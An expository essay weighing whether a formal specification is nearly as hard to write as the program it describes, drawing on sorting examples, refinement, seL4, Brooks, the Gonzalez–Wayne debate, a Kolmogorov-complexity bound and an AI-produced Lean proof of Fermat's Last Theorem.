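# Is formally specifying what an AI should do nearly as hard as building it?

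## What a formal specification is and what is being compared

A formal specification is a statement, in a mathematical language, of what a system must do, precise enough that people can prove things about the statement. The implementation is what runs, either a written program or, for most current AI, a trained model. The field of formal verification connects the two with proofs, which are machine-checked arguments that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation.

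Researchers have produced such proofs for operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. Anyone who wanted one for an AI system would first have to write down what the AI should do, and people disagree about how much work that is. Some think a complete specification of a complicated system is about as complicated as the system itself, while others think it can be far simpler.

Specification, implementation and proof require very different work from people. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The implementation is 16,700 lines of the programming language Rust. The accompanying development in Lean, a language and program for checking proofs, is 237,000 lines. AI agents did most of the proving, and nobody has to read or trust their work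 because Lean checks every step. People do have to read the Lean version of each cryptographic standard, the theorem attached to each public function, and the list of assumptions, because Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, The Lean Language Reference).

Reading a formal specification can be slow. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) reports that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand the claim of the main theorem about seL4 well enough to give two lectures on it. seL4 is the best-known verified kernel, the privileged core of an operating system.

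### Specifying a sorting function

Sorting a list of integers is about as simple as programming tasks get, and everybody knows what the result should look like. Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, uses it to show how much a specification can leave out. Call the input list A, its length n, and the output list R. An obvious start is to require that R is a list of n integers in increasing order:

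Rᵢ₋₁ ≤ Rᵢ for every i with 0 < i < n

A function that ignores its input and always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 satisfies this. A University of Washington slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, has the same gap, with a one-line loop that sets each a[i] to i. So Heiser adds a membership condition, that every element of the output occurs in the input:

Rᵢ ∈ A for every i with 0 ≤ i < n

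This rules out the counting function but still allows [0,0,1] as the result of sorting [1,0,1]. It even allows a program that copies the first element of the input n times, since that output has the right length, is in order and contains only elements from the input.

What is missing is that each integer must occur equally often in both lists. Heiser declines to write this down even semi-formally, "as I'm sure I'd stuff it up". The online textbook chapter *Insertion Sort With Multisets*, from Software Foundations, does write it down, by treating the contents of a list as a function from each value to the number of times it occurs. Let count(v, L) be the number of positions in the list L that hold the value v. The full specification is then:

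(Rᵢ₋₁ ≤ Rᵢ for every i with 0 < i < n) and (count(v, R) = count(v, A) for every integer v)

The output [0,0,1] now fails, because it has two zeros where the input [1,0,1] has one.

A correct sorting program meets both the first, weak version of the specification and the last one without any change to its code, though the proof gets harder at each stage. The final formula is also shorter than the series of patches that led to it, because equal counts already guarantee equal length and membership, which no longer need separate conditions.

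Heiser's post is wrong to describe the membership version as sufficient whenever the numbers in the input are all different. For the input [2,1], that version accepts the output [1,1], which has the right length, is in order and contains only elements from the input, but is not a correct sort. Requiring strictly increasing order would fix this. Heiser is one of the researchers behind seL4, and the mistake concerns sorting, a standard example in the field. It is a small specification error, meaning a difference between what a specification requires and what its authors or users wanted, including anything they left out.

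Whether the final formula is free of such errors depends on what the user wants. Someone who sorts customer records by age may want customers of the same age to stay in their original order. Programmers call this stable sorting, and the formula needs another condition to require it.

### Refinement

A sorting function takes an input, returns an output and stops. A kernel or an AI agent keeps running, so its specification has to describe sequences of states. Refinement is the usual way to connect such a specification to a more detailed description. The detailed description refines the specification if it allows only behaviours that the specification allows.

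Wayne gives a small example in *Specification Refinement*. Two threads (parts of a program that run concurrently) share a counter that starts at 0. In the abstract description, each thread has two states, "start" and "done", and adds 1 to the counter when it moves from "start" to "done". When both threads are done, the counter must be 2.

Suppose the real system cannot read and update the counter in a single step. The detailed description adds a state, "inc". A thread moves from "start" to "inc" by copying the counter into a private variable, and from "inc" to "done" by writing back the copy plus 1. To compare the two descriptions, Wayne treats "inc" in the detailed one as "start" in the abstract one. A model checker, a program that explores the reachable states, finds a run in which both threads copy 0 and both write 1, leaving the counter at 1. The abstract description has no such run,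 so refinement fails. Wayne then adds a lock that makes each thread finish writing before another can copy, and refinement holds.

The implementation need not be able to do everything the specification permits, so a specification can leave choices open. For example, the abstract specification in Klein and colleagues' *seL4* (2010) lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread that is ready to run, while the code uses a particular rule to choose.

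Refinement is logical implication, so whatever satisfies the detailed description also satisfies the abstract one. Lamport (1996), in *Refinement in State-Based Formalisms*, uses a digital clock with tape over the minutes to show how easily a reasonable-looking specification can break this relation. The first specification makes the hour change at every step. With the tape removed, the clock no longer satisfies it, because the hour now stays the same for fifty-nine steps at a stretch, although the hour display behaves exactly as before. Lamport therefore allows steps that change nothing visible, such as Wayne's move from "start" to "inc". But a clock that has stopped for good also satisfies the amended version, so Lamport makes a second correction, requiring the clock to keep advancing.

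### What a proof covers and what it takes for granted

A functional specification covers all of a system's visible behaviour. A partial specification covers only some properties, such as "never crashes". Requiring only that the output be in order is a partial specification of sorting. A type declaration is also partial, as Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) points out. If the specification for a function called "inc" says only that it takes an integer and returns an integer, a version that subtracts 1 is provably correct. Engineers often choose partial verification because it takes less effort. According to *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, many companies verify a core of the code and check the rest by ordinary means, while others verify a model of the design and then write the program by hand.

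A functional specification does not cover every property of a program. Ho and colleagues prove that their code computes the right results, but not that its timing reveals nothing to an attacker. SymCrypt relies on separate testing for timing leaks.

A proof also rests on environment assumptions, the things it takes for granted about hardware, networks, users or the physical world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the logic. Let R be the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. Let S be the specification of the machine, which can mention only what the machine can sense or directly cause. Let E be the assertions about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The engineer must show

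E, S ⊢ R

that is, that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives an aircraft example that he credits to Jackson. The requirement is that reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, should be available only when the plane is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense whether the plane is moving on the runway, but it can read sensors that pulse when the wheels turn. So the specification is to enable reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. The environment assumptions are that the pulses are on exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. If both assumptions hold, software that meets the specification also meets the requirement.

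In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. The accident had several causes, but a major one was that the assumption about the wheels was false. Proving that the software met its specification would not have prevented the accident.

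Some assumptions are never listed. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of row-hammer attacks, which alter a memory cell without writing to it. Formal models of computers generally assumed that only a write could alter a cell. Such an attack shows that the model does not match the machine, but it does not refute a proof about the model.

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to be meaningful: the specification, the assumptions, the checker and any unverified code. For SymCrypt, it includes the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, Lean's checker and a handwritten description of certain processor instructions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what must be trusted about the input and output of CompCert, a verified C compiler. The formal account of the source code has to match what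 the user takes the code to mean, and the formal account of the output has to match how the real machine runs it.

The proof checker is probably the smallest problem, though it worries newcomers. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, describes a checker for machine-code proofs that came to fewer than 2,700 lines. Lean's strictest procedure runs a proof through several independently written checkers. Even then, the theorem statement can still contain human error.

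### Four meanings of "nearly as hard"

The claim that specifying a system is nearly as hard as building it could be about length, hours of work, the chance of error, or whether a correct specification exists at all. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Length is the easiest to measure. The usual figure is the specification ratio, which is the number of lines in the specification divided by the number in the implementation. The ratio can be very different if measured in person-months. It also depends on which implementation is used, since the same two-clause specification of sorting applies to both a ten-line program and an elaborate library routine. Ho and colleagues' 237,000 lines of Lean include the proofs, so that total doesn't measure the length of the specification.

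Hours of work include the time spent finding out what people want, which the line count may not reflect. The SymCrypt team began with published standards that already contained pseudocode, and it copied them line by line where it could. The team's effort therefore doesn't include the time others spent deciding what the algorithms should do. A team without such standards would have to do that work itself.

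The chance of error matters because there is no higher standard to check a specification against. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write specifications, counts a specification as faithful if it accepts exactly the behaviour that the informal description allows. A specification can therefore fail by rejecting good results or accepting bad ones. But the informal description may be ambiguous, and Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only final authority on whether a specification is correct.

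Expert review can miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes a specification, written by the language model GPT-4, for a function that finds the common elements of two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", even though a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it.

Whether a formal specification exists at all is a different question, because more time and care may not produce one. Computer Things discusses "leftpad", a function that pads text on the left until it reaches a given width. Several people have proved versions of it correct, meaning that the result has the right number of characters. But some users want the output to look aligned on a screen, which depends on the font. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms have the same number of characters but often different widths. It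 is hard to see what formula would capture "people will perceive this as aligned".

Jackson finds the same difficulty wherever a specification has to refer to the physical or social world. An airline's staff use the word "flight" without trouble, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson replaces "flight" as a basic term with "trip", defined as a take-off and the next landing by the same plane. Observers can recognise those events reliably, so the definition is about as exact as anyone could ask. But it covers only part of what the airline meant by a flight, and somebody has to judge whether that part is enough.

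## The case that a full specification is as hard as the program

Part of building an airline's software is deciding what counts as a flight, and some people think such decisions are most of the work. The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Frederick Brooks, whose *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in working out a program's concepts: its data, the relationships among them, its algorithms and its functions. The accidental ones lie in expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a machine.

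Brooks asked whether any new tool could make programmers ten times as productive. If the accidental difficulties take up a fraction *a* of the effort, removing all of them speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which reaches ten only if *a* is at least 0.9. Brooks believed the essential part already took most of the time, in which case the gain would be less than twofold.

Brooks expected formal verification to be important for things like secure kernels. But a proof can only establish that a program meets its specification, and Brooks thought the hardest part of building software was "arriving at a complete and consistent specification". He argued that much of building a program is debugging the specification.

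Brooks didn't expect this work to shrink. Physicists can find laws while ignoring most of the detail in the world, but a description of a program that ignores the detail often leaves out what matters about it. Much of the detail is also arbitrary. A program has to fit institutions and other programs that different people designed at different times, and a programmer can't work out what they did from any general principle. Clients also don't know what they want in enough detail. Even a request to make the new system work like the old manual one is too simple, because clients never want exactly that.

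Brooks even thinks clients cannot specify a modern product exactly until somebody has built some versions and they have tried them. If so, nobody can finish the specification first and then compare its difficulty with that of building, because building is partly how people find out what to specify.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) gives a recent example. Dubray owns a restaurant and built its payment software with AI models, which later audited it and found seven gaps in how it handled failures. One gap involved payments for which the card processor approves less than the full bill. An early draft of the fix refunded these payments automatically, until Dubray supplied a rule against it. The register can't restrict refunds to particular employees, so the draft would in effect have let every employee issue them. The rule came from how the restaurant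 is run, and no formal analysis of the code could have found it.

The same software mishandled an arbitrary detail of the kind Brooks describes. When the register repeats a payment request, the processor replies with an error that identifies the existing payment. The code looked for the identifier in the wrong part of the reply, so a recovery procedure could never run. The tests missed this because they used an emulator of the processor that contained the same mistake. A single probe of the processor's own test service revealed it.

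Dubray's formal model has 530 lines, 157 for the register and 373 for its surroundings, which is about a fifth of the payment module's 2,725. But the model covers one order on one terminal and leaves out tips and split bills. The AI agents also derived it from the finished program, after most of the decisions had been made, so its length is weak evidence of how much work it would have taken to write the specification first.

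Brooks argues from experience and gives no measurements. The work he calls essential includes design as well as specification, so it covers choosing an algorithm, which is part of building the program. Someone could therefore accept his account of essence and still think a formal specification is much easier to write than the program.

### When a document has to generate the program

For almost forty years before Brooks wrote, people had hoped for "automatic programming", in which a computer would turn the statement of a problem into a program that solves it. Brooks cites the software researcher David Parnas, who argued that in most cases people have to specify the method of solution as well as the problem. Brooks allows exceptions such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem, many methods are known, and explicit rules exist for choosing among them.

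The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes a similar objection to coding agents that write programs from documents. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code*, Gonzalez (2026) argues that a document precise enough to reliably generate a working program has to become code, or something very like it. (Wayne disputes the slogan in the title.) Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, OpenAI's system for assigning coding agents to open tasks on a team's board, which OpenAI published as a specification document with a reference implementation in the programming language Elixir.

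Much of the document looks like a program. It lists the fields of each data record with their types, and it gives the startup procedure in pseudocode. It also has a formula for how long to wait before retrying after a failure, in milliseconds:

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

The system waits 10 seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait before each later one, up to a default maximum of five minutes, which it reaches at the sixth retry. A programmer would write almost exactly the same formula in the code.

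Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony from the document in Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she had to prompt the agent to fix. Even after the error messages stopped, the system made no progress on a test task that asked for an empty code repository. The document was already one sixth the size of the Elixir implementation, and Gonzalez doubts that making it longer would improve it. She compares a longer version to the map in a Borges story that is as large as the empire it depicts.

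OpenAI had better results. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that OpenAI's agent Codex built the Elixir version in one shot. They then had it implement the specification in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and write that it "succeeded in every language", though they don't say how they judged success. They used these versions to find ambiguities in the specification and kept revising it and the implementation together, much as Brooks would have expected.

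Gonzalez's failed build is weak evidence by itself. It was one attempt, with a different agent and a less common language. Gonzalez also doesn't establish whether the broken Haskell program violated the specification, which would be the agent's fault, or satisfied it and still did nothing useful, which would mean the specification was incomplete.

Her other example is YAML, a text format that many programs use for their settings. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with conformance tests, yet Gonzalez says that the vast majority of implementations don't fully conform. This shows that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee correct programs. But it also suggests that implementing YAML is harder than specifying it, since people managed to write the specification and most implementations still fall short of it.

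The one-sixth figure doesn't support equal length either, though it is only a rough guide. One section of the Symphony document is "intentionally redundant" to help coding agents, but the document also leaves some matters to each implementation, such as which actions an agent may take without approval. The document is also informal, and a formal version could be longer or shorter.

How much detail a specification needs depends on what its users would accept. Symphony's list of goals has one line about retries, which specifies exponential backoff, meaning waits that grow by a constant factor. The formula satisfies that line, but so would one that starts at five seconds and triples each time. If users don't care about the exact waits, the line is enough and the formula belongs in the code. Gonzalez's argument is stronger for details that users do care about, because somebody has to write those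 down in either the specification or the code.

Gonzalez also argues that writing a specification, whatever its length, should be harder than coding, because its purpose is to make people think before they code. Anyone who wants to save time is probably better off writing the program directly. She quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who argued that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that formal symbols allowed later mathematicians to advance. On this view, people who write in English instead of code still need precision, but they give up formal notation, which is the best tool for achieving it.

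### Systems that may have no specification

Some systems may have no full specification to write. In *Proofs in the Wild*, Dodds (2024) describes working on proofs about parsers, cryptography and protocols at Galois, a contract research company. *Specifications Don't Exist*, a Galois article that grew out of a talk in late 2024, sets out Dodds's conclusions about specifications.

Dodds imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would be extremely expensive, but people basically know how to do it, because they have already verified a compiler. If the aliens wanted a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove, because nobody has a formal account of what a web browser is.

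According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- They are mathematically clean, so that fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write them.
- They are easy to reason about, so that people can understand the system by studying the specification.
- They are encapsulated, with a clear boundary between the system and everything else, and they describe what happens at that boundary.
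- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
- They are stable, so that small changes to the system don't require large changes to the specification.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description well, and they are also the main successes of formal verification. Dodds thinks they are a tiny and unrepresentative group. If AI makes proofs cheap, he expects people to verify these systems quickly and then get stuck.

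Other systems usually have too many informal specifications, which are incomplete and contradict one another. Galois asks clients for a specification and may receive two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the system behaves differently from the document, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When Dodds asks whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often have never thought about it. They usually don't need to, since engineers can build a working system without having an opinion on everything it might do.

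PDF looks like a good candidate for formal specification. Programs that read it are parsers, which are on Dodds's list, and it has a well-maintained standard and many implementations. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it for SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Galois worked with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and created a new language, DaeDaLus, to describe document formats.

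Many PDF files don't follow the standard. If a file won't open, the user is likely to blame the program that reads it, not the one that created it. So every PDF reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, some files were clearly good and others clearly malicious, but Galois couldn't classify most of them. Galois's final specification doesn't match what real PDF readers do or settle what they should do.

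A full specification of a PDF reader, including how it handles faulty files, seems to be harder than the program, since many people have written PDF readers and nobody has produced an agreed specification. A programmer can repair a faulty file in any way that works, but someone writing a specification needs other people to accept the choice. Declaring one reader correct by definition would make its code the specification. Insisting on the strict standard would lead readers to reject faulty files, which would annoy their users.

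But the PDF example is a weaker argument against partial specifications. Dodds notes that the Rust compiler can guarantee that a program written in safe Rust has no memory errors, whatever else it does. That guarantee would cover a PDF reader without anyone having to decide what a PDF is. Dodds also thinks that most systems have a core that obeys some formal specification, and that the difficulty starts outside that core. More systems can become specifiable too, as compilers and kernels did through methods that took half a century to develop.

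### A lower bound on the length of a specification

A short mathematical argument supports one version of the claim, which is about length. If some program can be proved to satisfy a specification, then the specification can't be much shorter than the shortest description of a program that satisfies it.

Fix a programming language and a system of formal proof. Let S be a specification written as a string of bits, and let |S| be its length. For any program p, let K(p), the Kolmogorov complexity of p, be the length of the shortest program that prints the text of p. K(p) can be much smaller than the length of p, because a short program can sometimes generate a long one.

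Let B be a search program that takes S as input. B goes through all pairs (p, π) of bit strings in order of total length and checks whether π is a valid proof that the program p satisfies S. Each check is mechanical and always finishes. B prints the first p that passes, called p*, and stops.

Since B with input S prints p*, the two together are a description of p*. Let c be the length of B plus a small allowance for combining it with S. Then:

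K(p*) ≤ |S| + c

Therefore |S| ≥ K(p*) − c, where the constant c depends on the programming language and the proof system but not on S. If every program that satisfies S takes at least ten million bits to describe, S must have at least ten million minus c bits.

The argument needs a program that satisfies S and a proof that it does, or B will search forever. The proof system also has to be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The need for a proof excludes some short specifications, such as "print a billion-bit string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print". Such a string exists because there are more billion-bit strings than there are shorter programs. The specification fits on one line, yet every program that satisfies it has at least a billion bits. The bound doesn't apply because B never finds a proof. Bennett (2012) notes in *What increases when a self-organizing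 system organizes itself?* that nobody can prove of any particular string that it is incompressible in this way.

The constant B also matters, because it includes a proof checker and a formal account of the programming language, which could easily come to thousands of lines. The bound is therefore useful only for systems whose shortest description is much longer than B, which rules out the two-clause specification of sorting.

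### Why the bound leaves out most of the work

The main reply to this argument is that it leaves out the time B takes. B tries candidates blindly, and there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, a length equal to only about 125 characters of text. Few useful programs have proofs that short. A million-line program could have a one-page specification without violating the bound, as long as B's search would eventually find the program. Programmers spend much of their time finding a program that works, and the bound does not include that work.

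*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that takes a specification fixing one output for every input. The algorithm spends a tenth of its time listing proofs to find programs that provably meet the specification within a proven time limit. It spends another tenth computing those limits for the given input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit found so far. The algorithm is longer than the specification by only a constant amount. If the time limits are quick to compute, then on large enough inputs it takes at most about five times the lowest provable time limit.

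Hutter's method also needs a fixed amount of computation at the start, so a specification alone is not enough in practice. This amount grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter calls the estimates "tremendous", and for a 1,000-bit proof the estimate is more than 10^300 steps. Hutter adds that the result doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

The bound leaves out computation, which Bennett's idea of logical depth measures. An object's depth is roughly how much computation it takes to produce the object from a description close to the shortest possible. A random string has a long description but little depth, because a program can simply print it. Bennett also defines depth for pairs: y is deep relative to x if all the near-shortest programs that compute y from x run slowly. An efficient program may be deep relative to its specification. Most of the work of building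 it would then remain, even though the specification contained nearly all the information needed to produce it. Nobody has measured the depth of real software, and Bennett points out that it is impossible to prove that an object is shallow.

So the bound can't show that specifying takes as much effort as building. It supports that claim better when a program is long because it contains many arbitrary facts. A payroll program needs the tax rates of every place where it operates, and a specification that requires correct pay must include them too, because no search could recover them from a shorter text. Similarly, nobody could have deduced where the card processor puts the identifier of an existing payment, which is the detail that Dubray's software got wrong.

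## The case that a specification can be far smaller than the program

A payroll program also contains many decisions that its users don't care about, such as how it stores the list of employees. Wayne (2026) uses such decisions to argue for the opposite view in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a reply to a comic strip that makes the same claim as Gonzalez. For Wayne, a specification corresponds to the set of all programs that satisfy it, and a piece of code is one member of that set. The specification and the code are different things whenever the set has more than one member.

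Wayne calls a specification sufficient if the person who wrote it would be satisfied with any program in the set. In symbols, let Prog(S) be the set of programs that satisfy the specification S, and let Good be the set of programs that the person would be happy with. Then S is sufficient if

Prog(S) ⊆ Good

and at least one program satisfies S. A sufficient specification may exclude many programs that the person would also have liked. This makes it an easier target than the standard in Verus-SpecGym, where a faithful specification has to accept exactly the right behaviour.

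In Wayne's example, a business person asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. An AI coding agent can already produce a program from that sentence, but the program might be a command-line script, a phone app or a large piece of office software, and the business person will probably be unhappy with it. So they add that it should be a text box on a website. This rules out many programs but still leaves open which web framework to use, whether the answer appears in a second box or a pop-up, and whether a mile is 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609 kilometres. If the business person is happy with whatever the agent then produces, the two sentences were a sufficient specification.

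Whether the specification is sufficient depends on who will use the answer. The three conversion factors turn 100 miles into 160, 161 and 160.9 kilometres. Someone planning a drive can accept any of these, but a surveyor would have to add a sentence about precision to the specification.

The business person also found out what was missing by looking at a program they didn't want. Brooker (2025) describes building software with AI as a similar loop, where the developer keeps answering "yes, and" or "no, but". That fits Brooks's view that people learn what they want from versions they can try. The final specification may be two sentences long, but the work of writing it includes all the rejected versions.

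Wayne thinks programmers will still have to write formal specifications. In Wayne's experience other people can't do it, and Cucumber, a tool meant to let business people write them, failed.

### The good-faith assumption

In a footnote to the definition of "sufficient", Wayne explains that the person has to be satisfied with any implementation "within reason", meaning one that makes a good-faith attempt at the task. A program that converts miles to kilometres and also mines cryptocurrency doesn't count.

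The argument depends on this footnote. The mining program is a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres, so it satisfies both sentences. Without the assumption of good faith, the two sentences are not sufficient, and neither is almost any other short request. The business person would have to rule out mining, then sending the user's data to strangers, then whatever else a careless or hostile implementer might add. If Fair is the set of programs that someone might write in good faith, what Wayne needs is

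Prog(S) ∩ Fair ⊆ Good

The request can be short because much of its meaning is in Fair, which nobody has defined. A human programmer, or an AI model that has learned what people usually mean, may infer the missing definition well, but a proof checker doesn't infer it at all, which is why Heiser's counting function could pass as a sort.

Wayne's argument also doesn't show that specifications are short. A specification could consist of the full text of a program followed by "or any other program with the same outputs". Infinitely many programs would satisfy it, so it differs from the code, but it is slightly longer. To show that a specification can be much smaller than the code, one has to identify what makes it shorter.

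### Leaving choices open

One source of savings is that the specification can leave a choice to the implementer. The scheduler in the seL4 kernel is a good example, because *seL4* describes it at two levels. The abstract specification comes to roughly this:

```
threads ← all runnable threads
switch to any one of threads
OR
switch to the idle thread
```

The idle thread is what the processor runs when it has nothing else to do. The more detailed level, which the team calls the executable specification, fixes a method:

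```
for each priority, from highest to lowest:
    for each thread in the queue for that priority:
        if the thread is runnable, switch to it and stop
        otherwise, remove it from the queue
switch to the idle thread
```

The second version is only a little longer, but it needs a queue for every priority, and the rest of the kernel has to keep those queues correct. When a program changes the priority of a waiting thread, the C code has to move the thread from one queue to another. The queues also repeat information that the kernel already stores with each thread, so the team had to prove that the queues always match that information. The abstract specification of the scheduler needs no queues.

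The abstract specification is loose, and therefore shorter, only where the designers thought users could accept any implementation choice. It gives the exact format of the arguments and error codes that programs exchange with the kernel, because programs would break if these changed.

The specification still relied on the good faith of the people implementing it. The abstract scheduler may switch to the idle thread even when other threads are waiting, so a scheduler that always did this would satisfy the specification without ever running anybody's program. The gap did no harm because nobody on the team was going to write such a scheduler.

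A choice that looked harmless can also start to matter when people want something new from the system. In a later paper, also titled *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues prove that the kernel can divide programs into partitions and stop secrets from leaking between them. (The proof doesn't cover leaks through fine-grained timing.) An open choice is dangerous here because an implementation could base it on a secret. Suppose an attacker has two runnable threads, and the kernel runs the first if some secret bit in another partition is 0 and the second if it is 1. The abstract scheduler allows this because both threads are runnable, but the attacker can read the secret from the order in which they run.

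The team therefore had to remove every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. In the new specification, the scheduler gives each partition a fixed-length turn in a fixed order, and within a partition it picks the runnable thread with the highest priority. Making the specification more deterministic took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, nearly as much as the 26 spent on the security proofs. The original specification was shorter partly because it didn't cover secrecy.

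### Stating one property

A partial specification is shorter because it ignores most of what the program does. Rust's guarantee of memory safety is an unusually successful example. The Rust guide to unsafe code lists six kinds of behaviour the core language tries to prevent. They include following a pointer to memory the program no longer owns, letting two threads access the same memory without coordination while one writes to it, and producing a Boolean value that is neither true nor false.

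The list takes up about a page and applies to a ten-line script as well as to a web browser. A formal version would be longer, since the list refers to other rules, such as those on when two pointers may refer to the same memory. But its length wouldn't depend on the program, so the specification ratio, measured in lines, approaches zero as programs get bigger.

The guarantee leaves out a great deal. According to the same guide, a Rust program can get stuck forever, leak memory or "delete the production database" and still be "safe". Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* adds logic errors to this list. For example, a hash table relies on equal values having equal hashes (numbers that tell the table where to look). If a programmer breaks this rule, the table may give wrong answers or never finish, but the program still counts as memory-safe.

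The short specification of memory safety is valuable because memory errors are common and dangerous, but it covers only a small part of what people want from a browser. A program that does nothing would satisfy it. People also want the browser to work, and they get that through ordinary programming and testing.

### Stating a goal that takes a long search to reach

A specification is smallest relative to its program when the goal is easy to state but very hard to reach. Mathematics has the clearest examples, because the statement of a theorem works like a specification and its proof like an implementation. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true will accept any valid proof, and Lean can check whether a proof is valid.

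Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and it ran to 129 pages.

In August 2026, a team of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote about 13 million lines, including 29,511 theorems.

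That makes the specification ratio one to 13 million, though the second number is somewhat inflated. About 2.5 million of the lines are boilerplate generated by a program, and Anthropic estimates that about 7% of the rest come from failed early attempts. Formal proofs are also longer than human ones. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains that mathematicians call the ratio between the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. The Lean proof has about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, largely because Wiles could cite earlier results while the agents had to prove whatever Lean's library lacked. At 40 lines a page, Wiles's 129 pages come to roughly 5,000 lines, so even his proof is thousands of times longer than the statement.

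The lower bound on the length of a specification allows this because it doesn't count the search for a proof, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Even starting from a published proof, the agents produced about six billion tokens (the small chunks of text that language models write) to put it into Lean.

The agents also had to write many specifications of their own. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University research group, describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each statement specified what an agent had to prove. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. So the parts still had to be specified even though the whole had a one-line specification, but people didn't have to write or read the specifications of the parts.

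Trusting a proof of Fermat's theorem doesn't require trusting the prover either. A valid proof establishes the theorem even if the prover is hostile, so the only way to cheat is to exploit a fault in the checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes such a fault. In some versions of Lean, the compiled code for cutting up strings differed from the logical definition of the same operation. The company's researchers used the difference to derive a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. Their trick works only for proofs that rely on compiled code, which Lean lists as an extra axiom, and Claude's proof uses only the three standard axioms.

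### The definitions behind the statement

The goal is one line long partly because it uses a name. In Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, the whole statement is "FermatLastTheorem", which refers to a definition in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. Written out, the definition is:

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers n ≥ 3 and all nonzero natural numbers a, b and c

This relies in turn on definitions of natural numbers, addition and powers. These are all part of the specification, because a mistake in any of them would change what the theorem means. If somebody defined aⁿ as 1 for every a and n, the theorem would reduce to 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which can be proved in one line.

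Smaller changes matter too. If a, b and c can be any real numbers, the statement is false, and HepLean, a Lean library for physics, gives the counterexample 1³ + 1³ = (∛2)³. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* also includes a slightly relaxed version that is equivalent to the original for natural numbers, but trivially true for the rational numbers or any other system where one can divide by anything except zero.

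The specification of Fermat's theorem, including the necessary definitions, would still probably fit on a page or two. The agents' definitions of far more advanced objects, such as modular curves, aren't part of it, because the final statement doesn't use them. A bad definition of a modular curve could have wasted the agents' time but couldn't have changed what they finally proved.

Other theorems need far more definitions. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check a theorem about "liquid vector spaces", a recent invention that connects analysis with algebra. The theorem takes a few lines to state, but it refers to condensed abelian groups, p-Banach spaces and Ext groups, which each need further definitions. Buzzard (2025), a mathematician who works on Lean, recalls that fewer than ten lines of Scholze's text reduced the theorem to a simpler statement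 about undergraduate-level objects. The community took six months to formalise the eight-page proof of the simpler statement, and more than a year to formalise those few lines. The lines needed proofs as well as definitions, so the time they took is only a rough guide to how much work the specification took.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, argue that the complexity of a statement can be unrelated to the complexity of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem has a simple statement and a very hard proof. But an elementary property of something with a complicated definition can be easy to prove, and then most of the work is in the specification.

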